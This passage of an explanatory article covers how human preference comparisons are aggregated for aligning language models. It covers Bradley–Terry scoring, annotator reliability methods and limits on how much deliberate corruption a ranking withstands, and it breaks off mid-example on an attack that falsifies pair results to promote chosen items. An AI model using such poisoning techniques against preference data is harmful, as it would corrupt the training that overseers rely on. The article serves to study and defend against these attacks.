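# Robust aggregation of human preference data for aligning language models: what it can and cannot guarantee

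## What is aggregated, and what would make the result trustworthy?

Robust aggregation of human preference data combines many people's judgements about which of two texts is better into one ranking, using statistical methods that still give a sound result when some of the judgements are bad. Developers of language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, use these judgements for alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. They show people, called annotators, pairs of responses, ask which is better, and train the model towards the kind that annotators chose. Each judgement is called a comparison. Annotators get tired, misread instructions, disagree with one another and occasionally cheat. How much this affects the model depends partly on how developers combine the comparisons.

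### Collecting comparisons

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, and most people find it much easier to recognise one than to compose one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives this as a main reason why comparisons work so well as training data. The usual screen shows a prompt, two responses side by side and a short scale. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use remembered information about them, used a five-step scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Developers often discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only which response was preferred.

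Some teams collect whole rankings. For InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons, but these carry less information than 36 separate judgements because one person produced them all in one sitting. When the team shuffled the comparisons together as if they were unrelated, the model they were training overfitted after a single pass through the data.

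Preference labels are noisy even when annotators are careful. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. People also disagree with themselves. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 75 comparisons after three days, they preferred the same response in 68% of them. This rose to 74% where they had first rated the response "much better" and fell to 59% where they had rated it "slightly better". The sample is small, but the result suggests that some apparent disagreement between annotators comes from individuals being inconsistent.

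Lambert points out that the winning response is only better than the other one on the screen, and both may be wrong.

### What developers do with the comparisons

The simplest use is to rank several responses to one prompt. *CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) starts with n responses to a prompt and has annotators compare each pair K times. An algorithm works out the ranking from these comparisons, and developers use it to pick good and bad examples for training. Fifteen responses make 105 pairs, so comparing each pair ten times takes 1,050 judgements for a single prompt. Few projects collect nearly that many, and *CURATRON* notes the lack of public datasets in which several judges compare the same responses.

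More commonly, developers feed the comparisons into training with no explicit ranking in between. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a model to follow instructions, then train a second model, the reward model, to score responses, and finally adjust the first model so that its responses score highly. Write x for the prompt, y_c for the chosen response, y_r for the rejected one and r for the reward model's score. For each comparison, training tries to make this quantity small:

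reward-model loss = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The loss is 0.69 if the two responses score the same, 0.13 if the chosen one is two points ahead, and 2.13 if it is two points behind.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the language model's own probabilities can do the scoring. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives to response y, and π_ref(y|x) the probability that a frozen copy from before this training gives to it:

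DPO loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log[π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)] )

The number β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. The formula is the reward-model loss with β times a log-ratio in place of the score.

Under both losses, a comparison pulls on the model in proportion to σ of the amount by which the rejected response currently outscores the chosen one. A comparison that contradicts the model by two points gets a weight of 0.88, while one that agrees with it by two points gets 0.12. This is sensible when the model is wrong and the annotator is right, but it also amplifies wrong labels. If someone flips the label on a pair that the model already orders correctly by two points, the flipped comparison pulls about seven times as hard as it would have with the correct label.

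Comparisons are also used to rank whole models. On Arena, a public website formerly named Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for one or declare a tie. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the site turned these votes into a leaderboard. The site gave each model one score, choosing the scores that best fit all the votes. A tie counted as one win and one loss for each model, and a decisive vote counted as two wins for the chosen model.

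### From comparisons to a ranking

Most of these procedures assume that comparisons are generated from a preference matrix P, whose entry P_ij is the probability that an annotator prefers item i to item j. An item may be a response or a model. Since one of the two must win, P_ij + P_ji = 1. Researchers observe only the share of wins in a finite number of comparisons, not P itself.

The Bradley–Terry model adds a strong assumption: every item has a single score w_i, and

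P_ij = 1/(1 + exp(−(w_i − w_j))).

A higher score is better, and equal scores give even odds. (Nguyen and colleagues write the formula with the signs reversed, which makes low scores good.) Only the differences between scores matter, so adding five to every score doesn't change the probabilities. The logit function, logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), converts a preference back into a difference in scores: logit(P_ij) = w_i − w_j. A preference of 50% has a logit of 0, one of 73% has a logit of about 1, and the logit grows without limit as the preference approaches 100%.

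Suppose annotators compare each pair of three responses ten times. A beats B 7 times, B beats C 6 times, and A beats C 8 times. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Here the two smaller gaps add up to logit(0.7) + logit(0.6) ≈ 1.25, and the direct gap is logit(0.8) ≈ 1.39. A gap of 1.25 implies that A should beat C about 7.8 times in ten, which is too close to 8 to distinguish with so few comparisons. If C had beaten A 8 times instead, the direct gap would have been −1.39, and no set of scores would have come near all three results.

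Repairing bad data depends on this consistency requirement. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 14 score differences determine all 105 pairwise probabilities among 15 responses, so most of the probabilities are redundant and a false one can be inconsistent with the rest.

There are many ways to get from win counts to an order. Four of them come up constantly:

- Maximum likelihood picks the scores under which the observed comparisons are most probable. Arena's calculation did this with one score per model, and reward-model training does the same with a neural network supplying the scores.
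- The Borda count adds up an item's share of wins against each opponent. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, counting wins is enough.
- The Copeland score counts the opponents that an item beats by a majority. In the version that *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods* (2025) sets out, a tie earns half a point.
- Rank Centrality, from Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012), in *Rank Centrality*, imagines a walker who stands on one item, picks another at random and moves there with a probability equal to the share of comparisons that the other item won. An item's score is the share of time the walker spends on it in the long run.

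The names vary across the literature. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and Wainwright, 2015) uses "Copeland" for counting all wins, which most other authors would call Borda.

Applied to the three responses, the four methods give these results:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count (wins) | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Copeland score | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Maximum likelihood (score, with C set to 0) | 1.33 | 0.44 | 0 |
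| Rank Centrality (share of visits) | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

All four methods put A first and C last. Borda and maximum likelihood always agree on the order when all pairs have equally many comparisons, because the fitted Bradley–Terry probabilities reproduce each item's total number of wins. In simulations with Bradley–Terry data, Negahban and colleagues found that Rank Centrality was as accurate as maximum likelihood. Only Copeland ignores margins, so it can pick a different winner from Borda when one item wins more pairwise majorities but another wins by larger margins.

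Nguyen and colleagues measure how wrong a ranking is by its ranking distance, the fraction of pairs it puts in the wrong order. If the true ranking is A, B, C, then B, A, C has one wrong pair out of three and a distance of 1/3, while the complete reversal has a distance of 1. The measure weights all pairs equally. Among fifteen responses, swapping the best two gives a distance of 1/105, the same as swapping the worst two, although a developer who trains on the top response will care far more about the first mistake.

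### What "robust" means

Robust statistics is the study of methods that keep working when some of the data break the assumptions. The standard illustration compares the mean with the median, the middle number. For the numbers 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, both are 5. If an attacker changes the 7 to 700, the mean jumps to 143.6 while the median stays at 5. Changing the 3 to 700 instead moves the median, but only to 6. An attacker who changes two numbers can raise the median no higher than 7, but one who changes three can put it anywhere. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) uses the same contrast and defines a method's breakdown point as the largest share of corrupted data that it can tolerate.

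A single comparison is either a win or a loss, so it can't take an extreme value like 700, and one false judgement in ten moves a win share by only ten percentage points. The effect of false comparisons therefore depends on how many there are and which responses they compare. In the example, B and C are the two closest responses, with nine wins and six. Flipping two of B's wins over C, out of thirty judgements in total, makes it seven to eight and reverses their order. Converting win shares to logits makes huge values possible again. If a false pair of entries shows one response winning 99% of the time, its logit is 4.6, more than three times the largest gap in the honest data, and at 100% it is infinite.

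Researchers in this field use "robust" for different properties, and a method can have one without the others. Shah and Wainwright mean that a method needs no model. They proved that counting wins finds the best k items for any preference matrix, as long as the gap in average win probability between item k and item k + 1 is large enough for the amount of data. Halving that gap requires about four times as many comparisons. Their proof assumes that every comparison is an honest random draw from the matrix, so its guarantee does not cover dishonest answers. Huang and colleagues call a leaderboard robust if removing a few votes leaves its top models in place. Nguyen and colleagues use the word to mean resistance to an adversary who can alter results at will.

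### Recovery, stability and validity

It helps to split the question of trust into separate tests of a ranking.

Recovery means that the ranking matches the order implied by the uncorrupted preference matrix, which is the assumed true model. Ranking distance measures how far the two orders differ. Nobody knows the true matrix for real annotators, so researchers mostly establish recovery by mathematical proof, or by simulations in which they choose a true matrix, corrupt it and compare the method's ranking with the original order.

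A ranking is stable if it survives small changes in the data, and anyone who has the data can check this. Huang and colleagues define stability exactly for leaderboards. The set of top k models is stable at level α if removing any share of the votes up to α leaves that set unchanged. In the worked example, removing three of B's six wins over C moves C into second place by the Borda count, while A stays first. Stability alone is weak evidence that a ranking is trustworthy, since an alphabetical ranking is also stable because it ignores the votes.

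A ranking is valid if it orders items by what alignment is meant to achieve. Checking this requires a standard from outside the comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gave an early warning about this. It trained models on the judgements of hired labellers, then used labellers from the same company to evaluate the results. It called this "perilous" because good marks would show that the model had fitted the labellers' judgements, but not whether those judgements captured "what we really care about". The InstructGPT team noted a related problem, which was that their contractors had to guess what the person who wrote a prompt had wanted, and could guess wrong.

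A ranking can do perfectly well on recovery and stability and still be invalid. Suppose a user asks whether to take a double dose of a medicine after missing one, and doubling would be dangerous. Response A is a warm, fluent yes, Response B is a dry but correct no, and Response C is a refusal to answer. Annotators without medical training prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 60% and A to C 80%, and a thousand honest comparisons per pair match these rates exactly. Every method in the table returns the ranking A, B, C. Its distance from the annotators' true preferences is zero, and someone would have to remove hundreds of comparisons to move A out of first place. But a developer who cares about safety wants the order B, C, A, which reverses two of the three pairs.

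No one in this example lied or was careless, so a robust method has nothing to remove. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that before developers ask how to combine annotators' answers, they should ask whether the answers are preferences at all, because people readily answer questions on which they have no settled view. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The verdict can therefore depend heavily on which annotators are counted, though this doesn't show that the second verdict was right. They also concede that consistency checks don't catch consistent misreadings. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every retest while measuring something other than what the developer meant.

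Nguyen and colleagues ask whether one can identify the comparisons that an adversary corrupted and filter them out while computing a ranking, using a feasible amount of data and computing time, even when many comparisons are missing. They answer yes to each part. Their main claim is that their algorithm, built on the redundancy of the preference matrix, "provably recovers an ε-optimal ranking with high probability", which means a ranking whose distance from the true preferences is at most ε. They also describe the work as "recalibrating values" in preference datasets and as a contribution to "more reliable and ethically aligned AI models". The theorems address only the recovery of the ranking. The broader claims also depend on a premise that the theorems assume, that the honest comparisons already express the values a model ought to have.

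## Can unreliable annotators be found and given less weight?

Developers could protect a ranking by giving unreliable annotators' comparisons less weight, but they rarely know which annotators are unreliable. Most preference datasets contain no correct answers to check against, so developers have to infer reliability from the comparisons themselves, mainly from which annotators agree with each other.

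### How often annotators agree

In recent datasets, two annotators who judge the same pair of responses agree between half and four fifths of the time. In a typical case, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 compared each of 5,651 pairs of machine-written research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, close to the 72.6% among InstructGPT's contractors, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. *TaP* (2025) found agreement of nearly 80% on 300 samples. At the low end, the three people who picked the better response for *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' emotional intelligence, agreed 57.6% of the time on average.

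Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so researchers often report a statistic called kappa, which subtracts the agreement that luck would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means annotators agree as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they always agree. For the research reports, κ was 0.43 overall, 0.50 on law and regulation, and 0.35 on the arts. The three pairs of raters in *AttuneBench* had κ values of 0.23, 0.21 and −0.02.

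Using expert annotators doesn't eliminate disagreement. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair. The two experts gave different labels 50.1% of the time, including cases where one expert chose a tie and the other preferred one response.

Some published figures are far higher than these because the developers filtered the data first. *HelpSteer2* (2024) collected up to five labels per item, kept the three that agreed most and removed annotators who often disagreed with others, which raised its κ for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reported 0.890 after keeping the three closest labels and dropping pairs on which even those three were far apart. If five people chose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three would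 choose the same one, so keeping the three that agree most would give 100% agreement on every pair. The effect is weaker with the real annotators, who used a six-step scale and sometimes numbered only three, but a κ measured after this kind of filtering is still weak evidence of how often people agreed before it. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) used the three to five individual labels behind each HelpSteer2 pair and reported 0.389 for preferences, and 0.268 for MultiPref.

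### Carelessness, limited skill and near-ties

Annotators disagree for several reasons, and only some of them are reasons to trust a person less. A careless annotator sometimes gets even obvious pairs wrong. An annotator with limited skill handles obvious pairs well but does worse as the difference gets subtler. When two responses are about equally good, even excellent annotators will disagree, and giving them less weight for it would penalize them for chance.

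Near-ties account for much of the disagreement between annotators. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which had people compare machine-generated research ideas, two humans gave the same verdict on only 44% of items, but they picked opposite winners on just 10%. On the rest, one saw a tie and the other a winner. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read two responses before choosing between them. Those who went back and forth between the responses at least twice disagreed with others more often, which looks like indecision over a close choice. Re-reading went with more agreement, which is consistent with some disagreement coming from haste.

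Jha's result is evidence against near-ties as the main explanation. On MultiPref, expert and crowd majorities differed on 48% of comparisons between closely matched models and 51% of those between models of very different quality. If near-ties caused most of the disagreement, it should have fallen as the quality gap widened. The test is rough, though, because a weak model sometimes writes the better answer to a particular prompt, and half the experts' "majorities" were split decisions that a tie-breaking rule settled.

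Unclear instructions can also cause disagreement. When *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) improved its instructions, the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. Reliability therefore depends partly on the task, and an annotator who looks poor on one project may do well on another.

Planting questions with known answers is the obvious way to catch careless annotators. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgements for failed attention checks, incomplete responses or other abnormal behaviour. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that people who pass such checks still contradict themselves. One annotator rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the difference between consistent and inconsistent people, so developers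 can't use those traits to screen for consistency when hiring.

Asking annotators to justify their choices doesn't help much either. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between AI responses and then explain why. On 200 trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected and told them they had picked it. They missed the swap 91% of the time, and their explanations were as long as those for choices they had actually made and took as long to write. The page didn't show the two responses side by side, so the missed swaps may reflect people's memory more than how they made the original choice, but a plausible explanation is still poor evidence that someone chose carefully.

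### Why repeated judgements help

The cheapest remedy needs no information about individuals: ask several people and take the majority. Suppose five annotators each have a 70% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The majority is right when three, four or all five are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

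Five mediocre annotators thus do the work of one who is right 83.7% of the time. Three would reach 78.4% and eleven about 92%. The gain depends entirely on the assumptions. If each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right just 32% of the time, so repetition makes things worse. If all five fall for the same misleading cue whenever one of them does, the majority stays at 70% however many people join. If they share one verdict on half the pairs and judge independently on the rest, it reaches about 77%. (Errors that most annotators share come up again under "Can aggregation correct errors that most annotators share?")

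A simple majority also ignores differences in skill. If one annotator is right 90% of the time and four others are right 60% of the time, the majority is right 78.6% of the time, so the developer would do better to use the first annotator alone. The best way to combine independent votes is to weight each by the logit of the annotator's accuracy. The strong annotator then gets a weight of 2.20 and the others get 0.41 each, so the strong one outvotes the other four combined. Someone who guesses at random gets a weight of zero, and someone who is wrong more often than right gets a negative weight, because the reverse of their answer is usually right. Setting these weights requires knowing how accurate each annotator is.

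### Estimating reliability without an answer key

It is possible to work out people's accuracy without ever seeing a correct answer, as long as they judge the same pairs. Suppose each comparison has a right answer, annotator j finds it with probability p_j, and errors are independent. Annotators j and k agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate A_jk is p_j p_k + (1 − p_j)(1 − p_k). Write d_j = 2p_j − 1, which is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for a coin-tosser and −1 for someone who is always wrong. The formula then simplifies to

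2A_jk − 1 = d_j d_k

Say X and Y agree 74% of the time, X and Z 58%, and Y and Z 56%. The three products are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves d_X² = 0.64, so d_X = 0.8 and X is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for Y and 60% for Z. (−0.8 is also a square root of 0.64, which causes trouble later.)

This calculation also shows when the model doesn't fit. In *AttuneBench*, raters 1 and 2 agreed 61.2% of the time, raters 2 and 3 62.6%, and raters 1 and 3 49.1%. If the raters differed only in accuracy, the first two figures would imply that raters 1 and 3 agree at least 52.8% of the time. The shortfall of under four points could be chance. It could also mean that raters 1 and 3 liked different things, and they were the two who differed most in age, sex and mental-health history. An accuracy model can't represent two people who disagree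 but are each right about their own preferences (see "What does a single ranking mean when people want different things?").

Real data have more annotators, more labels and many gaps, so researchers use an iterative version that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied it to preference data with three possible answers: A is better, B is better, or a tie. Each annotator gets a table of nine probabilities, called a confusion matrix. The entry C_j(t, k) is the probability that annotator j answers k when the truth is t. That makes it possible to distinguish someone who guesses at random from someone who says "tie" whenever the choice is hard. The procedure then alternates between two calculations:

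1. Start with a provisional estimate of the truth for each comparison, for example the share of votes for each answer.
2. Treat those estimates as correct and fill in each annotator's table. C_j(t, k) is the share of the time that j answered k, counting each comparison in proportion to the current probability that its truth is t. The average of those probabilities over all comparisons gives π_t, how common each answer is overall.
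3. Treat the tables as correct and update the truth. The probability of answer t for a comparison is proportional to π_t times the product of C_j(t, y_j) over everyone who judged it, where y_j is what annotator j said.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In the earlier example with X, Y and Z, suppose there are no ties and responses A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone votes. X prefers A, and Y and Z prefer B. If A is better, these votes have probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.072. If B is better, they have probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048. So A is better with probability 0.072/(0.072 + 0.048) = 60%, even though it lost the vote two to one.

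Each round makes the observed answers at least as probable as before, but the procedure can settle on a solution that is only locally best. It also tends to be overconfident. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, compared stated confidence with actual accuracy on 39 human-labelled datasets with reference answers, covering tasks such as image labelling and toxicity detection. Dawid–Skene was overconfident by an average of about 14 percentage points, while majority vote, taking the vote share as its confidence, was underconfident by about 12. Dependence between annotators is a likely reason for the overconfidence. When two people who are each right 80% of the time agree, step 3 gives their answer a 94% chance of being right, but if the second person only made the same snap judgement as the first, the chance should stay at 80%.

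### Combining reliability with scores

Dawid–Skene treats each comparison separately, so it does not use the fact that if A beats B and B beats C, A should probably beat C. Two newer methods add annotator reliability to the Bradley–Terry model, so they can check a person's answers against scores based on everyone's comparisons, including those of other pairs.

The first is CrowdBT, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2013. Annotator k answers according to the Bradley–Terry model with probability η_k and gives the reverse answer otherwise:

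Probability that k prefers i to j = η_k P_ij + (1 − η_k) P_ji

Annotator k is faithful if η_k is 1, answers at random if it is 0.5, and always answers backwards if it is 0. The algorithm jointly estimates the scores and η values that make the observed answers most probable.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, gave each annotator a sensitivity θ_k that multiplies the score difference:

Probability that k prefers i to j = 1/(1 + exp(−θ_k(w_i − w_j)))

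A person with a large θ_k notices small differences in quality, while a person with a θ_k of zero is guessing. When the algorithm adjusts the scores, it multiplies the effect of each vote by the voter's θ_k, so people with a θ_k near zero have little influence. A person with a negative θ_k tends to prefer the worse model, so each vote they cast for a model lowers its score.

The two parameters describe different failings. The table shows how often each kind of annotator prefers the better response, for three differences in score:

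| Score difference | Faithful annotator (η = 1, θ = 1) | Careless annotator (η = 0.9) | Insensitive annotator (θ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 60% | 56% |
| 2 | 88% | 80% | 73% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 90% | 95% |

A careless annotator who reverses one answer in ten is right at most 90% of the time, however obvious the choice. An insensitive annotator makes more mistakes than others on close pairs but is about as accurate on easy ones. Under models of either kind of error, everyone is expected to split on near-ties, so disagreement there doesn't count against anyone. This is the models' main advantage over counting how often a person disagrees with the majority. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, prefer a sensitivity parameter because the judges in their study are language models, which they say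 rarely act as adversaries but do differ in how well they spot small differences. The choice is less clear for paid human annotators, who may act as adversaries and also differ in sensitivity.

*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when annotators differ in reliability, estimating the differences gives more precise scores than treating everyone alike. The proof assumes that answers are independent, that every annotator has positive reliability and that the model is otherwise correct. In simulations, Xu and colleagues found that treating judges alike biased the estimated scores, and that collecting more data narrowed the error bars around the wrong values.

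Liu and colleagues tested am-ELO on Arena votes from 2023. Of 33,000 votes, they kept only the 4,321 (13%) cast by people with at least 50 votes, which left 42 voters and 20 models. On votes the algorithm hadn't seen, the improvement was small. The chance that a real win got a higher predicted probability than a real loss was 75.0% with one sensitivity for everyone and 75.8% with am-ELO.

The larger effects came from simulated sabotage. Liu and colleagues replaced the votes of some voters, always fewer than half, with random votes, ties, reversed votes or a mixture, then measured how far the ranking moved from the one computed on the original votes. Replacing votes with ties hardly mattered for any method. In the other three cases, am-ELO cut the disagreement with the original ranking to about 30% of what the methods without sensitivities produced. Nearly all the saboteurs ended up with a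 negative θ, and using that as the test for bad voters gave an F1 score, which combines missed saboteurs and false alarms, of about 90%. However, these saboteurs were easy to catch because they misbehaved on every vote and didn't coordinate. Someone who votes honestly on most pairs and lies about one model would look much more normal. The section "How much deliberate corruption can a ranking method withstand?" covers that kind of attack.

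### Does the trained model improve?

Huang, Zong and colleagues used estimates of annotator reliability in training. They ran Dawid–Skene on MultiPref and on the individual labels from HelpSteer2, dropped every comparison whose most probable answer was a tie, and trained on the rest. They also weighted each comparison by how strongly its annotators agreed on which response was better, with more reliable annotators counting for more. With their scaling, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split one gets 0.50, so contested comparisons still have considerable influence.

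The method was tested on two small models released in 2024, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with DPO and two of its variants. Another language model judged how often each model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. For Llama trained with DPO on MultiPref, the method raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 43.7% to 46.6% and the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 35.6% to 38.3%. Results for Qwen were mixed. Its Arena-Hard score fell from 78.2% to 77.1% with DPO, but its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 73.1% to 80.1% with SimPO, a variant that drops the frozen reference copy of the model.

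The largest gains came where ordinary training had made the model worse. Training Llama with SimPO on HelpSteer2 cut its Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%. The reliability method brought the score back up to 26.1%, which was still lower than before training.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from identifying good annotators. The method labelled 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, against 12% under an unweighted combination of the labels, so it removed many more contested pairs. For Llama with DPO, Huang, Zong and colleagues tried several versions:

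| Training data for Llama with DPO | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted labels | 43.7% | 35.6% |
| Without comparisons on which annotators reported low confidence | 45.2% | 36.1% |
| Dawid–Skene labels only | 45.4% | 37.5% |
| Dawid–Skene labels and agreement weights | 46.6% | 38.3% |

On Arena-Hard, discarding the comparisons that annotators felt unsure about worked almost as well as using Dawid–Skene labels. On AlpacaEval 2, Dawid–Skene labels did clearly better. Estimating reliability therefore seems to help, but part of the benefit can be had much more easily by asking annotators how sure they are. A language model judged both benchmarks, so the results don't show that people would prefer the new answers.

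### Two opposite worlds fit the data equally well

All these methods have a gap that no amount of data can close. In the CrowdBT formula, reverse every score, so that the best response becomes the worst. This swaps P_ij and P_ji. Now replace every η_k with 1 − η_k, so that faithful annotators become contrary ones. The probability that k prefers i to j becomes

(1 − η_k) P_ji + η_k P_ij

These are the two original terms in a different order. For a pair two points apart and an annotator with η = 0.9, the probability is 0.80. With the scores reversed and η = 0.1, it is still 0.80. Every possible dataset is therefore as likely under "A is best and people are mostly right" as under "A is worst and people are mostly wrong". In the earlier example, X, Y and Z would have the same agreement rates whether they were right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time or 10%, 20% and 40%.

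In am-ELO, multiplying all the scores and all the sensitivities by −1 leaves the probability of every answer unchanged. Xu and colleagues proved that, in models of this kind, the answers determine the scores only up to a shift and a non-zero factor, which may be negative. The true order therefore cannot be identified without a further assumption. When Liu and colleagues ran am-ELO from five random starting points with no constraint on the sensitivities, two runs produced one ranking and three produced its exact reverse.

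They fixed it by requiring the sensitivities to add up to 1, which they justify by assuming that most annotators act responsibly. The constraint actually assumes that annotators as a group are better than chance when each is counted in proportion to how sharply they discriminate. For example, sensitivities of 3, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 add up to 1, and there the algorithm treats four people out of five as contrary because the fifth is so consistent. Xu and colleagues and Xie and colleagues instead require every reliability to be positive, which fixes the direction but leaves no way to represent someone who answers backwards.

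A few comparisons with trustworthy known answers could also settle the direction, and they would test the assumption. Without them, "reliable" means "consistent with the ranking that the group's answers produce". Xu and colleagues say that their parameter does not measure objective correctness. In the earlier question about doubling a dose of medicine, most annotators preferred the friendly but dangerous answer. If one annotator were a doctor who always chose the safe answer, am-ELO would give the doctor a negative sensitivity and count each of the doctor's votes as a vote for the dangerous answer.

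Real groups do differ in this way. Jha found that experts and crowdworkers picked opposite winners in 9.2% of the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons where both experts agreed with each other and both crowdworkers did too. If a developer pools such groups, the larger or more uniform one will tend to define what counts as reliable. Reweighting can also make verdicts on harm stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale, so giving them less weight raises the combined harm rating.

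### What most datasets leave out

The methods also need data that developers often don't collect, since the usual practice is one label per pair. When *ResponseRank* (2025) used MultiPref to test a training method, it picked one of each pair's four labels at random to imitate typical data collection. With one label per pair, Dawid–Skene can't estimate reliability, because any set of answers is consistent with every annotator being perfect. CrowdBT and am-ELO still can on a leaderboard, where the same models are compared repeatedly, but not when each response appears in only one comparison. A reward model could connect the comparisons, since it scores all responses with a single function, but annotators who disagreed with its mistakes would then look unreliable.

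Annotators also need to answer enough questions for their reliability to be judged. Someone who is right 70% of the time will get five or fewer out of ten right about 15% of the time, and so look no better than someone guessing at random. With 50 questions, the chance of scoring half or less falls to about one in 400. These figures assume the correct answers are known, and estimating them at the same time takes more questions. On MultiPref, whose 227 annotators gave about 184 labels each on average, Huang, Zong and colleagues found that the annotators with the lowest reliability scores had mostly labelled very few comparisons. Wang and colleagues used over 6,400 annotators for about 40,000 pairs, which works out at roughly 20 to 30 labels per person. Spreading the work widely brings in more points of view but leaves too few labels from each person to judge their reliability.

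Finally, many datasets don't record which annotator gave each label. Jha examined four well-known datasets and could use only two. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same item, and the standard release of HelpSteer2 contains only averaged scores. A separate release of HelpSteer2 has individual labels but doesn't identify the annotators. Huang, Zong and colleagues worked around this by treating all the labels in first position as one person's, all those in second position as another's, and so on. This gave them six "annotators" for a dataset that about a thousand people had labelled. Training still improved on most measures. Since the six reliability scores don't describe actual people, the improvement on HelpSteer2 probably came more from dropping and down-weighting contested pairs than from identifying reliable annotators.

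## How much deliberate corruption can a ranking method withstand?

Unlike the saboteurs in the am-ELO experiments, a capable attacker would make the false comparisons agree with one another. How much of this a ranking method can withstand depends on what the attacker controls, and researchers have worked out the limits for two cases. If the attacker falsifies the whole result for certain pairs of items and leaves the other pairs alone, the limit is about a quarter of each item's pairs, provided that the pairs people compare are chosen at random. If the attacker instead controls some of the voters, whose answers mix with honest ones on every pair, the limit is half of the voters.

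The fraction of falsified pairs and the fraction of hostile voters measure different things. Suppose ten voters judge each pair and 5% of all voters are hostile. About 40% of the pairs then have at least one hostile voter. Counting all of these as falsified would put the total well over a limit of one quarter, yet on most of them nine honest voters outnumber one hostile voter. A limit on falsified pairs is far too pessimistic here. But a limit on hostile voters gives no protection against someone who can take over every comparison of a chosen pair.

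Both cases assume an attacker who knows the true scores and all the honest answers. In *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied a more limited attacker who can only add fake comparisons during data collection. They found that this attacker could still manipulate Rank Centrality and another standard method.

### An attack that leaves no trace

Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions*, studied falsified pairs. Their attacker can change the result for a pair, delete it or invent a result for a pair that nobody compared. They describe each item by a positive weight v_i, which is the exponential of its Bradley–Terry score, so that

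P_ij = v_i / (v_i + v_j)

Only the ratios between weights matter.

Their example has five items with weights of 7, 14, 14, 14 and 21, each divided by 70 so that they add up to 1. Item 5 is the best, items 2, 3 and 4 are tied, and item 1 is the worst. People have compared seven of the ten possible pairs. An attacker who wants to promote items 1 and 2 changes only the three pairs that link them to the others:

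| Pair | True chance that the first item wins | Reported chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1/3 | 7/11 |
| 1 and 4 | 1/3 | 7/11 |
| 2 and 4 | 1/2 | 7/9 |
| 3 and 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 and 5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| 4 and 5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |

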